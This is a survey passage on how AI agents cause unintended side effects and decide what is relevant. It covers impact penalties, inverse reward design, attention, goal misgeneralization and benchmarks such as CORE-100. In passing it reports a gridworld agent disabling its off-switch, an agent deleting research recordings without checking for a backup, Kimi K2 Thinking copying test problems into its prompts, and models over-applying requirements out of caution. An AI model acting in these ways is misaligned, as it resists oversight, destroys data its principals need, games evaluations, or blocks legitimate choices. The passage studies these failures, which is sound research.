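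Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replaced states with goals. Breaking expensive factory equipment makes it harder to achieve many different things, probably including whatever the designer really wanted. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue a range of other goals may therefore protect the right one without knowing what it is. Their formulas are:

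Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at the i-th extra goal after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Scale(s) is the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅) over all the extra goals, and λ sets how cautious the agent is. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being shut down keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost.

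Turner and colleagues chose the extra goals at random. In five gridworlds, the full version of their agent avoided the side effect every time. An ordinary agent failed in three of them. It jammed a crate into a corner in one, bumped into a person in another, and disabled its off-switch in the third. Surprisingly, as few as five random goals were enough, which is probably the best evidence for the idea.

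### Trouble with the default

Both results come from worlds small enough for a program to list every state. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that their exact measure isn't workable in anything larger. They also point out that doing nothing is not always harmless. If an agent driving along a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so measuring side effects against doing nothing would add no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

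*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes further problems with penalizing an agent's impact. An agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may put it back afterwards to avoid a penalty, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Comparing each action with inaction at that moment removes this incentive, but it also removes the incentive to shut the front door after opening it, when a draught might knock over a vase inside. In a world where small causes have large effects, a heavy penalty stops the agent from acting at all, while a light one allows real harm. This problem gets worse as the agent gets better at prediction, because it foresees more of the changes its actions cause.

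These measures also depend on what counts as a change. Amodei and colleagues note that a spinning fan is either constant or constantly changing, depending on how one describes it. Fodor's complaint about fridgeons was the same. On the research group's server, deleting 50 gigabytes of old temporary files and deleting 50 gigabytes of interview recordings both put the same amount of data out of reach, so a plain count of reachable states gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Extra goals that involve the recordings would give a reason, but somebody has to think of including them, and random goals may not involve the recordings. Lindner and colleagues conclude that these measures still need some notion of which effects are good or bad, which the default was supposed to make unnecessary.

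*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies this idea to oversight. It keeps the form of Turner and colleagues' penalty but replaces the extra goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller AI models, which avoids working out the best way to pursue every extra goal. The method raises λ after a harmful outcome and lowers it after a safe one. In coding tasks and text-based games, it held violations close to a chosen rate. It still needs someone or something to register the harm, so damage that nobody notices would lower λ and make the agent less cautious.

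### Treating the objective as incomplete

An agent could also assume that its instructions leave things out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares objectives with employment contracts, which never cover every case. Human workers fill the gaps by drawing on what their community regards as wrong, so a removal man knows not to break a vase even if his contract doesn't mention it.

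Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, whose co-authors include Russell, turn this into a calculation. The agent treats the objective it received as evidence about what the designer wanted, and takes into account the environment the designer had in mind:

P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β · E[w\* · φ])

An objective here is a list of weights on features such as "grass" or "dirt". The designer wrote w̃ but wants w\*, and φ records the features the robot encounters when it follows w̃ in the training environment. β measures how good the designer is at writing objectives. A candidate for w\* becomes more probable if following w̃ *in training* would have produced behaviour that the candidate scores highly. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate.

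In a test by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the designer trains a robot on a map of dirt and grass and forgets that lava exists. A robot that takes its objective literally may drive through lava on a new map. Their robot instead calculates that it would have behaved the same way in training whether the objective penalised lava heavily or not at all, so it can't rule out either possibility. It plans for the worst plausible case and goes around the lava.

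Uncertainty about the objective also changes which facts are worth finding out. The delivery robot can take a 4-minute route past someone who has a 50% chance of being asleep, or a 6-minute route that disturbs nobody. Suppose it thinks the household is equally likely to count waking someone as 8 minutes of delay or not to mind at all. Both routes then count as 6 minutes on average. Checking whether the person is asleep lowers the average to 5, and so does asking the household whether it minds. A robot certain that only time matters would gain nothing from either. The main attraction of the uncertain agents that Russell and his colleagues propose is that they have their own reason to check and to ask.

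The method has drawbacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and they expect it will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. Krakovna and colleagues add that the method assumes the objective is correct in the training environment. If the designer's mistake already caused harm there, the robot will treat that harm as intended.

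### Features that nobody represented

A more basic objection is that the list of features may leave out something that matters. If it contains grass, dirt and lava but not sleeping people, then every candidate objective gives sleeping people a weight of zero. However uncertain the robot is about everything on the list, it will still behave as though it were certain that waking people doesn't matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their method can't be expected to work unless the candidates include something close to the true objective. Turner and colleagues make the same criticism of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an earlier proposal by Russell and others in which an agent and a person work together towards the person's goals.

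One partial solution is to let the objective depend on raw sensor readings. In a harder version of the lava test, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square, and it still mostly avoided the lava. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier labelled some lava squares as "target", which left much less information for the later reasoning.

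In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu and Tomlin, 2020), a robot asks people to teach it features that its objective lacks. When someone pushes the robot's arm away from its planned path and none of its known features explains the correction, the robot concludes that its list of features is incomplete. It then asks the person to guide it from places where the missing feature is strong to places where it is weak. To teach it to keep away from a laptop, for instance, the person might move the arm from above the laptop to one side. The robot learns the new feature from these movements and adds it to its objective. On a real arm, this took less data and generalised better than inferring a whole objective from demonstrations. In a user study with a simulated arm, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) found that people could teach useful features and thought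 the procedure intuitive. Identifying the missing feature may not be the most efficient way to make up for it, though. In tests with a simulated teacher, *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) found that a rival method did better when features were missing.

All of this starts with a correction, so a person has to notice the problem and step in. That is reasonable to expect when an arm is moving slowly over a table. On the server, the first correction would come after the recordings were gone. If the research group had also forgotten about the backup, the correction would not come until someone needed the recordings.

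Agents built on language models have an advantage because they have learned many features from text, including backups, sleepers and lava, without anyone listing them. They still cause side effects. This happens more often because their training didn't teach them to act on a feature than because the network can't represent it.

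## How training determines what a neural network attends to

During training, a language model learns what to pick out as relevant, without being given a list of the facts that matter or rules for finding them. Much of this selection happens through a mechanism called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a type of network built around this mechanism, and most current language models are transformers.

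### One step of attention

A transformer represents each token of its input as a vector (a list of numbers) and revises the vectors in a series of layers. Attention is the step that moves information from one token to another. For example, when the network processes the word "delete", attention can bring in information from earlier words such as "backup", "folder" and "Tuesday".

1. The network multiplies each token's vector by three tables of numbers that it learned in training. The results are the token's query, key and value. Roughly, a query represents what information would be useful at that position, a key represents what kind of information a token has, and a value is the information itself.
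2. It compares the query for "delete" with each earlier token's key, by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. A better match gives a higher total.
3. It divides each total by √d_k, where d_k is the number of entries in a key. The result is the token's score.
4. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using a function called softmax. This raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results.
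5. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds them up. Later steps use this sum to revise the vector for "delete".

For all the tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, the formula is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) · V

Suppose the scores for "backup", "folder" and "Tuesday" are 2, 1 and 0, and ignore the other words. Raising e to each score gives about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values were the single numbers 10, 0 and 5, the weighted sum would be about 7.1.

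Even "Tuesday" has some influence, because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. Each weight also depends on the other words in the text. Adding a word with a score of 3 would reduce the weight on "backup" from 0.67 to 0.24, even though "backup" would match "delete" as well as before.

The division in step 3 keeps the scores moderate. Keys in the original transformer had 64 entries, so it divided the scores by 8, the square root of 64. Without the division, the scores in this example would be 16, 8 and 0, and "backup" would get more than 99.9% of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that weights that extreme are hard to adjust during training.

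Each layer runs several of these calculations, called heads, side by side. Each head has its own learned tables, and different heads can pick out different kinds of information. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains why some heads in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku attend where they do. In one example, the text mentions Aunt Sally, a later sentence breaks off after "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". An early head had added to the "Sally" token the information that the previous word was "Aunt". Later heads then matched the second "Aunt" with tokens that the network represented as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed that information from the keys, the model suggested generic names for aunts instead.

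### How training sets the weights

The learned tables stay fixed after training, while the attention weights differ for every text. Training adjusts the tables to reduce a number called the loss. In next-word prediction, the loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. If using the word "backup" raises that probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the loss falls from 1.61 to 0.69. The training algorithm calculates how a small change in each of the network's numbers would affect the loss, then shifts each number in the direction that reduces it.

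For the score s of a single token, the effect of a small change on the loss L is:

∂L/∂s = w · g · (v − o)

Here w is the token's weight, v is its value, o is the weighted sum of all the values, and g is the rate at which the loss changes with o. In the example, o is 7.1. If a higher o would reduce the loss, training raises the score of "backup", whose value is 10, and lowers the scores of the other two words, whose values are below 7.1. In general, a token's score rises if its information would reduce the loss more than the current mixture does. The change in score is also proportional to the token's current weight, so training is slow to raise the score of a useful token whose weight is near zero.

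What a network learns to pick out therefore depends on both its objective and its data. If no text in the training data continued differently depending on whether a backup existed, training would not teach the network to use that fact.

Next-word prediction rewards noticing almost anything, because almost any fact affects how some text continues. On a forum for system administrators, the next post may be a joke or a plea for help, depending on whether there was a backup. In a detective novel, the colour of the walls may matter. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) adds that language models pick up people's conventions and values in this way, since human writing relies on them throughout.

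Reinforcement learning on task success is much narrower than training on text. An agent rewarded only for freeing 50 gigabytes of disk space gains nothing by checking for a backup, and if slower attempts score lower, training discourages it from checking. Since reinforcement learning usually comes after training on text, it probably won't erase what the network knows about backups, but it can change which parts of that knowledge affect what the agent does. An agent may therefore explain why backups matter and then delete a folder without checking for one.

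### Which features win when several would do

A network could often reduce its training loss about equally well by using any of several features of the data. Most experiments on which feature a network learns to rely on predate today's agents and used small networks trained from scratch.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on pictures of coloured, textured shapes, then tested which properties a simple program could read off the networks' internal activity. The networks represented colour much better than shape when both predicted the label perfectly, and shape better than texture when those two did. Even before training, colour was the easiest property to read, followed by shape and then texture. Some properties became harder to read during training, although they predicted the label perfectly.

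A network can also rely on an easier feature over a more reliable one. In another experiment, the network received strings of ones and zeros. A hard feature, which required combining inputs that were uninformative individually, matched the label 90% of the time. The network came to rely on an easy feature even when it matched only 80% of the time. Hermann and Lampinen could recover the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. The audit date and the funder's rule in the server example are a similar combination, which a network may never learn if it can score fairly well without it.

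A follow-up, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), extended the image experiments to relations between objects.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many failures of this kind. It defines a shortcut as a rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. One network recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. Another seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays because it had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the image, and how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

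Geirhos and colleagues also trained a network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to tell them apart by position, and when the shapes moved, it did no better than guessing. Nothing in the training pictures showed that it should use shape instead. They add that a different type of network, which treats all parts of a picture alike, could not have used this shortcut, so the outcome also depends on the network's design.

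### The agent that ignored the coin

Agents also take shortcuts. CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player avoids monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. It was rewarded only for getting the coin, as the designers intended. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still skilfully avoiding the obstacles. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59% of levels, while a program that could only run and jump to the right got it in 55.5%.

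The coin also had no discernible effect on the agent's predictions of future reward, which come from a part of the network called the critic. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's predictions on 950 images with and without a coin. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, but when the researchers made that wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to assign high value to positions near the wall, while the part of the network that chooses actions had learned to go right.

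The agent can also keep responding to something that has stopped mattering. In another of their games, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests, even though half of the keys were useless.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. However, the designer has to know what to vary. Moving a coin is easy once someone has thought of it, but listing everything that happened to stay the same in an office agent's training is much harder.

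In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let the CoinRun agent ask an expert for help when it was unsure. It mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. They then trained a separate program to decide when to call the expert. When this program was given the game's images, it called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when there was none. When it was given only the agent's internal activity, it called more often without a coin (13.4%) than with one (6.1%), and seemed to respond to ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent probably doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, this omission was caused by training rather than by a designer's choice of vocabulary.

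The evidence is indirect, though. Many of the coins were on ledges, so the helper may have relied on the ledges instead of using a faint trace of the coin. Hermann and Lampinen found that features a network doesn't use are often still partly readable.

An agent built on a language model would certainly have a concept of a coin. The danger for such agents is that training never connects a fact they represent to their actions. This seems to be what happened when Kimi K2 Thinking copied test problems into its prompts, since it stopped once it had to keep reporting on the risk of doing so.

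### Whether attention weights show what matters to a model

A model's attention weights can be an unreliable guide to what it treats as relevant. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this on networks that classified texts and answered questions. These were recurrent networks, an older type that reads a text word by word, with attention added on top. The paper compared the weights with how much each word affected the answer, using a rank correlation in which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The average correlation was below 0.5 in every task.

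In "Attention is not Explanation" (2019), Jain and Wallace looked for different attention weights that would produce the same answer, and usually found some. In one negative film review, the network put a lot of weight on the word "waste". When they moved nearly all of that weight to the word "was", the network gave the same verdict.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the finding of weak correlations but disputed the argument from alternative weights. Attention weights are normally computed by a component trained together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace had replaced them by hand, one text at a time. The network's own weights may still have contributed to its answer, even if other weights would also have worked. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore saw attention as one possible explanation of an answer.

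Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether a network's attention weights contain real information by giving them to a much simpler model that looks at each word in isolation. In a task of finding diabetes in hospital records, this model scored 0.40 out of 1 with equal weights, 0.70 with weights it learned itself, and 0.75 with the original network's weights. It scored only 0.50 with weights that Wiegreffe and Pinter had trained to differ from the original ones while giving similar answers. However, in three of their six tasks, the original network did about as well when they forced it to weight all words equally, so its attention could hardly explain much in those tasks.

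The arithmetic of attention explains part of the disagreement. Attention weights add up to 1, so if every token's value were 5, the weighted sum would be 5 whatever the weights were. In a recurrent network, each word's vector already contains information about its neighbours, so moving weight from one word to another may change little. Jain and Wallace's results fit this, because the correlations were much higher in a simpler network that didn't mix information between words.

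Transformers mix information between tokens in every layer, so the words a head attends to may not show what information it is using. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to a seemingly unrelated "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia onto the "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08.

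An input that receives little attention can also matter a great deal. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studied a transformer trained on a problem in number theory and measured each input's effect by altering the network's internal activity at that input's position. The input with the largest effect, number 31, received almost no attention. Number 11 was one of the two inputs that received the most attention, but its effect was not among the ten largest.

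Increasing a model's attention to something doesn't necessarily change its behaviour either. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased the attention that small open models paid to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24%. Their earlier experiments had suggested that these words help models keep track of context. The change had no effect on two models, seemed to harm a third, and had mixed effects on a fourth that roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya measured the increase only over short distances, so it may have been smaller over the longer distances where they tested behaviour.

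Kadem and Zheng (2026) review this debate in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* and conclude that attention is a partial but useful signal. The weights are good for forming a hypothesis, which researchers then have to test by switching heads off or altering them. This seems right, because an attention weight doesn't show whether the model would have acted differently if the information it attended to had been different.

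### Whether learned attention solves the relevance problem

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that current AI has "side-stepped the frame problem". Older programs tried to work through every possible course of events, while attention lets a language model go straight to the plausible ones. There is a good case for this, because attention is graded and depends on context. A fact can matter slightly, and "water" can get a high weight in a text about cleaning a floor and a low one in a text about gardening. Nobody had to write rules for these weights, so Dreyfus's regress of rules doesn't start.

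Attention also deals with part of Fodor's worry that anything might bear on anything else. A head that compares every pair of tokens in a million-token context window calculates about 500 billion scores. R2D1 got stuck examining everything it then ignored. A transformer of this kind also examines everything, but this is feasible because each score takes only simple arithmetic, which computers can do for many pairs in parallel, whereas R2D1 had to prove each implication.

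But attention compares only what is in the context window. The window may contain the sentences "the bomb is on the wagon" and "pull the wagon out" but not the conclusion that the bomb will come out too. The network has to produce that conclusion, either in its other layers, which hold much of what it learned in training, or in a chain of thought. And if nobody has opened the backup log, attention can't find the entry about the failed backup until the agent decides to open the log.

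Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, asked models to choose a route to a library and say which of ten facts about the city affected the choice. Several leading models consistently scored well. This is evidence that they can judge which facts are relevant when given a list, which is easier than finding the facts themselves.

*An Overview and Discussion on Using Large Language Models for Implementation Generation* (2025) objects that attention picks out relevant tokens but does not inherently encode causal rules or logical constraints. This is true of the mechanism, but a trained network can learn such rules from its data.

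The objection from past data is more serious. Sperber and Wilson's answer to Fodor depended on a match between what comes easily to mind and what is worth thinking about. In a neural network, training supplies that match, but only for the objective it used and the situations it covered. The CoinRun agent was very good at picking out what was relevant in levels with the coin on the right. Language models have learned from far more varied data, so what they learned about relevance carries over to far more situations. But reinforcement learning may then tune their judgments of relevance to finishing tasks, and those judgments can then differ from their principal's.

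A philosopher who wanted to know *how* relevance is possible could also object that a trained network is just another system that somehow picks out what is relevant, as people do. Researchers have made some progress on explaining how by tracing what happens inside the network. Kamath and colleagues found attention heads that select the right answer to a multiple-choice question by attending to a token that the network already represents as the correct answer. Luger and colleagues later found that one of these heads does something more general. It seems to pick out whatever content the model has already marked as relevant, whether the text is a quiz, a review or a conversation, though they are not fully convinced that this is a single behaviour. If they are right, relevance is determined before that head acts, and explaining it means tracing how earlier layers mark content as relevant.

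## Tests of whether language models notice unstated facts that matter

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, which is wrong because the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a later test by the company Opper AI, in which only five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials.

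The question drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that one of the main themes was the frame problem, in the wide sense of working out which unstated facts matter. The question doesn't mention where the car is, so the model has to supply that fact and then let it outweigh the short distance. At least one of the failing models could supply that fact when prompted. Jo put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times, with the distance at 100 metres, and it recommended walking every time. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself in 95% of cases.

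### How much the missing fact counts

Li and colleagues measured how much weight the missing fact carries in a model's decision. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because these allow exact readings of how probable each answer is. Their score is:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking. The score was calculated for distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for trips to the car wash and to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

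If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, its score for the car wash would be negative at every distance and would hardly vary. None of the seven models behaved like this. In each, the score for the car wash fell with distance along much the same curve as the score for coffee, only lower. For Qwen3-32B, the score at 10 metres was 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash. The unstated need for the car lowered the score, but 4.9 still makes "walk" about 130 times as probable as "drive". The model preferred driving only once the distance reached 2 kilometres for the car wash and 5 kilometres for coffee.

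OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to recommend driving in the original question. Its preference for walking was weak even for coffee 10 metres away, with a score of 0.9, so a modest drop was enough to bring the score to −2.1 for the car wash. Its score still fell with distance, as the others' did. The original question alone would have suggested that the model understood the problem, when it mostly just had a weaker preference for walking.

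These scores come from the answers models gave before writing any reasoning. In their other tests, Li and colleagues let models answer as they normally would.

### Which requirements models miss

Li and colleagues also built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts in which a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, conflicts with an unstated requirement. The requirements fall into five families. In *presence* scenarios, an object, like the car, has to be at the destination. In the other four, the method can't do the job (carrying a sofa on foot), a precondition fails (driving on a flat tyre), the business doesn't offer the service, or a step or time window is missing (the shop is closed).

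Across 14 models, average accuracy on the prompts where a requirement applied was 84%. It was 61.5% for the presence family and 82% to 93% for the others. Perhaps presence is harder because walking does get the person to the car wash, so the wrong answer looks like a complete solution. On 19 scenarios that came in three versions, accuracy rose from 70% with the strongest cue to 84% with the weakest. This reliance on the cue resembles the shortcuts that networks learn in training, although the prompts don't show where it came from.

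### Why a right answer is weak evidence

A model might answer "drive" because it inferred that the car has to be at the car wash, or because it tends to choose the safer option in any question about walking or driving. Distinguishing these explanations requires a second question in which the car isn't needed, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. If the model still answers "drive", it probably didn't take the need for the car into account the first time.

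Li and colleagues built a second benchmark, CORE-100, on this principle. It has 100 scenarios in two versions that usually differ by only a word or two. In one of them, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the need for a car. Human raters had to agree on the right choice in both versions, and the edit had to reverse it. The measure is called selectivity:

S = P(C when the requirement holds) − P(C when it does not)

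Here C is the choice, such as driving, that respects the requirement. A model that always gets both versions right has a selectivity of 1. A model that always chooses C scores 0, because it makes the same choice whether or not the requirement holds.

In July 2026, ten models each answered every prompt seven times. Claude Opus 4.6 chose C every time the requirement held and 18.4% of the time when it did not, so its selectivity was 1.000 − 0.184 = 0.816. DeepSeek R1 chose C 96.4% of the time when the requirement held and 12.1% of the time when it did not, so its selectivity was 0.843. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the ordinary test, but DeepSeek R1 was better at telling the two versions apart.

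| | Chooses C when the requirement holds | Chooses C when it does not | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 18.4% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.87 |

CORE-100 directly tests whether a requirement is relevant to a model. All ten models applied absent requirements more often than they missed real ones. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 usually made the same choice whether or not the requirement held. The requirement was not relevant to it in those scenarios, even though it answered correctly whenever the requirement held. Similarly, an agent that never deletes large folders would spare the research group's interview recordings, but it would also spare them if there were three backups.

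A preference for caution can be reasonable. Driving when one could have walked wastes a little petrol, while walking to the car wash without the car wastes the trip, so a model that is unsure whether a requirement applies may do well to assume that it does. But this caution protects people only when the model knows which option is safe. The human figures are somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues used the raters' own agreement to decide which scenarios to keep.

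Some models still missed requirements that did apply, and most of those misses again involved presence. On the 16 presence scenarios, GPT-5.4 chose correctly only 47% of the time when the requirement held, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were always right. Adding a clause that stated the requirement, such as that the couch was far too heavy to carry, raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80% to 97%. An irrelevant clause of similar length, about the couch's light gray cover, made almost no difference. Since stating the requirement corrected most of these misses, they look like failures to take it into account.

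### Seeing the problem and answering anyway

Models can fail even when the request includes the fact that matters. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 requests for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request included numbers that could prompt a calculation. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised the problem and declined to work out a plan in 54.8% of cases, and eight of the 12 models did so in fewer than 30%. The more numbers a request contained, the worse the models did.

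The Chinese model GLM-5.1 pointed out the impossibility and then went along with the request in 44% of its responses. Wu and colleagues took responses of this kind from four models and asked the models about the underlying fact on its own. More than 90% of the new answers were right. The models knew the relevant fact and had mentioned it, but they completed the task anyway. That is closer to discounting or indifference than to omission, although a model might have assumed that the user wanted the arithmetic regardless.

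These percentages are little evidence of how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that had already made a strong model fail. They describe the benchmark as a way to expose weaknesses. Every request contains an impossibility, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Short warnings in the prompt greatly improved the results, but this may be partly because they made models more willing to object in general.

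### Making the model state its task

Jo tested which kinds of prompt fix the car wash answer. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user's car was parked in the driveway at home raised its success rate from 0% to 30%. Telling it instead to write down the situation, task, action and result, in that order, raised the rate to 85%. In all 17 correct answers, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong ones it had described the task in terms of the person. This suggests that how a model frames its objective affects which facts it then uses. The result also fits with Li and colleagues' finding that an extra clause helps. Their clause stated the requirement itself, whereas the car's location helps only a model that has already identified the requirement.

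The improvement depended on the rest of the prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 100 correct answers out of 100 with the same steps. But when the steps were part of a prompt of more than 60 lines, written for a product that coaches people in job interviews, it succeeded 0% of the time with one user profile and 30% with another. The longer prompt also told the model to lead with specifics, and Jo thinks this made it commit to an answer before reasoning. One response first recommended walking, then correctly explained that the car had to be at the car wash.

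Jo's experiments include no version of the question in which walking is the right answer, so they can't show whether the steps made the model notice the car or only made it more likely to say "drive". The task statements are some evidence that it noticed. But when Li and colleagues tried three similar instructions on four models with CORE-100, only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity, and only by 0.04. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first had raised its score on HOB by 9 percentage points, but it lowered selectivity on CORE-100 by 0.04. In another test, asking DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent resource in the question was missing lowered its selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53, because it began to answer as if the requirement nearly always applied.

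Automatic grading can go wrong in the same way. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mark other models' answers and told it what requirement each scenario was about. In the versions where the requirement was absent, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the response, its marks were right every time.

### A test named after the frame problem

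Oka's 2025 benchmark tests something easier, because the prompt states all the facts. The model chooses a route to a library given ten facts, including that an apartment building could collapse at any moment, that trains are delayed and that mimosa flowers are in bloom. It then learns that a path is closed and that the user also wants to take a train to a museum. This changes which facts matter. For example, the train delays had no obvious bearing on the walk to the library, but they could affect the trip to the museum.

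Oka gave this one prompt, without worked examples, to 13 models five times each and scored the answers out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The small open models all averaged 28 or less, and some often gave no usable answer.

The grader was GPT-4o, itself one of the models tested, and Oka acknowledges that its marks still need to be compared with human ones. The marks cover clarity and flexibility as well as the selection of facts, so a model that writes well can score highly without being especially good at judging relevance. The test has only one scenario, with no version in which a given fact stops mattering, so it can't show that any particular fact affected a model's choice. A model that sorts a list of facts well could still fail the car wash question, because the important fact there isn't listed.

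### Finding what matters morally

Something similar may happen with moral judgements. Most tests of moral reasoning use short stories, or vignettes, with nearly everything irrelevant already removed. In a story where someone "steals" medicine for a sick child, the morally relevant facts are obvious from the wording. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared six models with lay people, first on 12 vignettes from earlier research and then on 12 new ones. In the new ones, they left out morally loaded words and buried the relevant features among irrelevant details.

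In each experiment, more than 580 people compared pairs of answers without an answer key. Among other things, they judged which answer had better identified the morally relevant features. Kilov and colleagues used these judgements to estimate a score β for each model, with the lay answers set at zero. The estimated chance that raters prefer the model's answer to the lay one is 1 / (1 + e^−β), which is 50% when β is 0.

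| | Vignettes from earlier research | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 (58%) | no clear difference |
| OpenAI o1 | +0.24 (56%) | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | −0.21 (45%) |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

Four models did better than the lay answers on the older vignettes and none did worse, but on the new ones three did worse and none did better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse at judging how important each feature was. No model was clearly worse at giving reasons for the features it picked out or at reaching an overall conclusion. The weakness seems to be in finding what matters, and it is fairly small, since even the lowest-scoring model would win about two comparisons in five.

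The new vignettes were unpublished, so models could not have seen them in training. They also used plainer language and included more irrelevant detail than the old ones. Any of these differences could explain the change. The "lay" answer for each vignette was the best of several, which makes the comparison harder for the models. Kilov and colleagues also had professional philosophers answer the new vignettes, and raters did not clearly prefer the philosophers' answers to the lay ones either. Lay people may be good at this task, but if raters can't recognise expert answers, their preferences could reflect style as much as moral perception.

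Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that research of this kind has been too pessimistic. Lazar also co-wrote the paper by Kilov and colleagues, but the reply deals mainly with a different benchmark, MoReBench. In MoReBench, philosophers list the points that a good analysis of a dilemma should cover, and models lose marks for each point they miss. Strong models typically score around 60% to 75%. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write the list themselves. Lists by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points.

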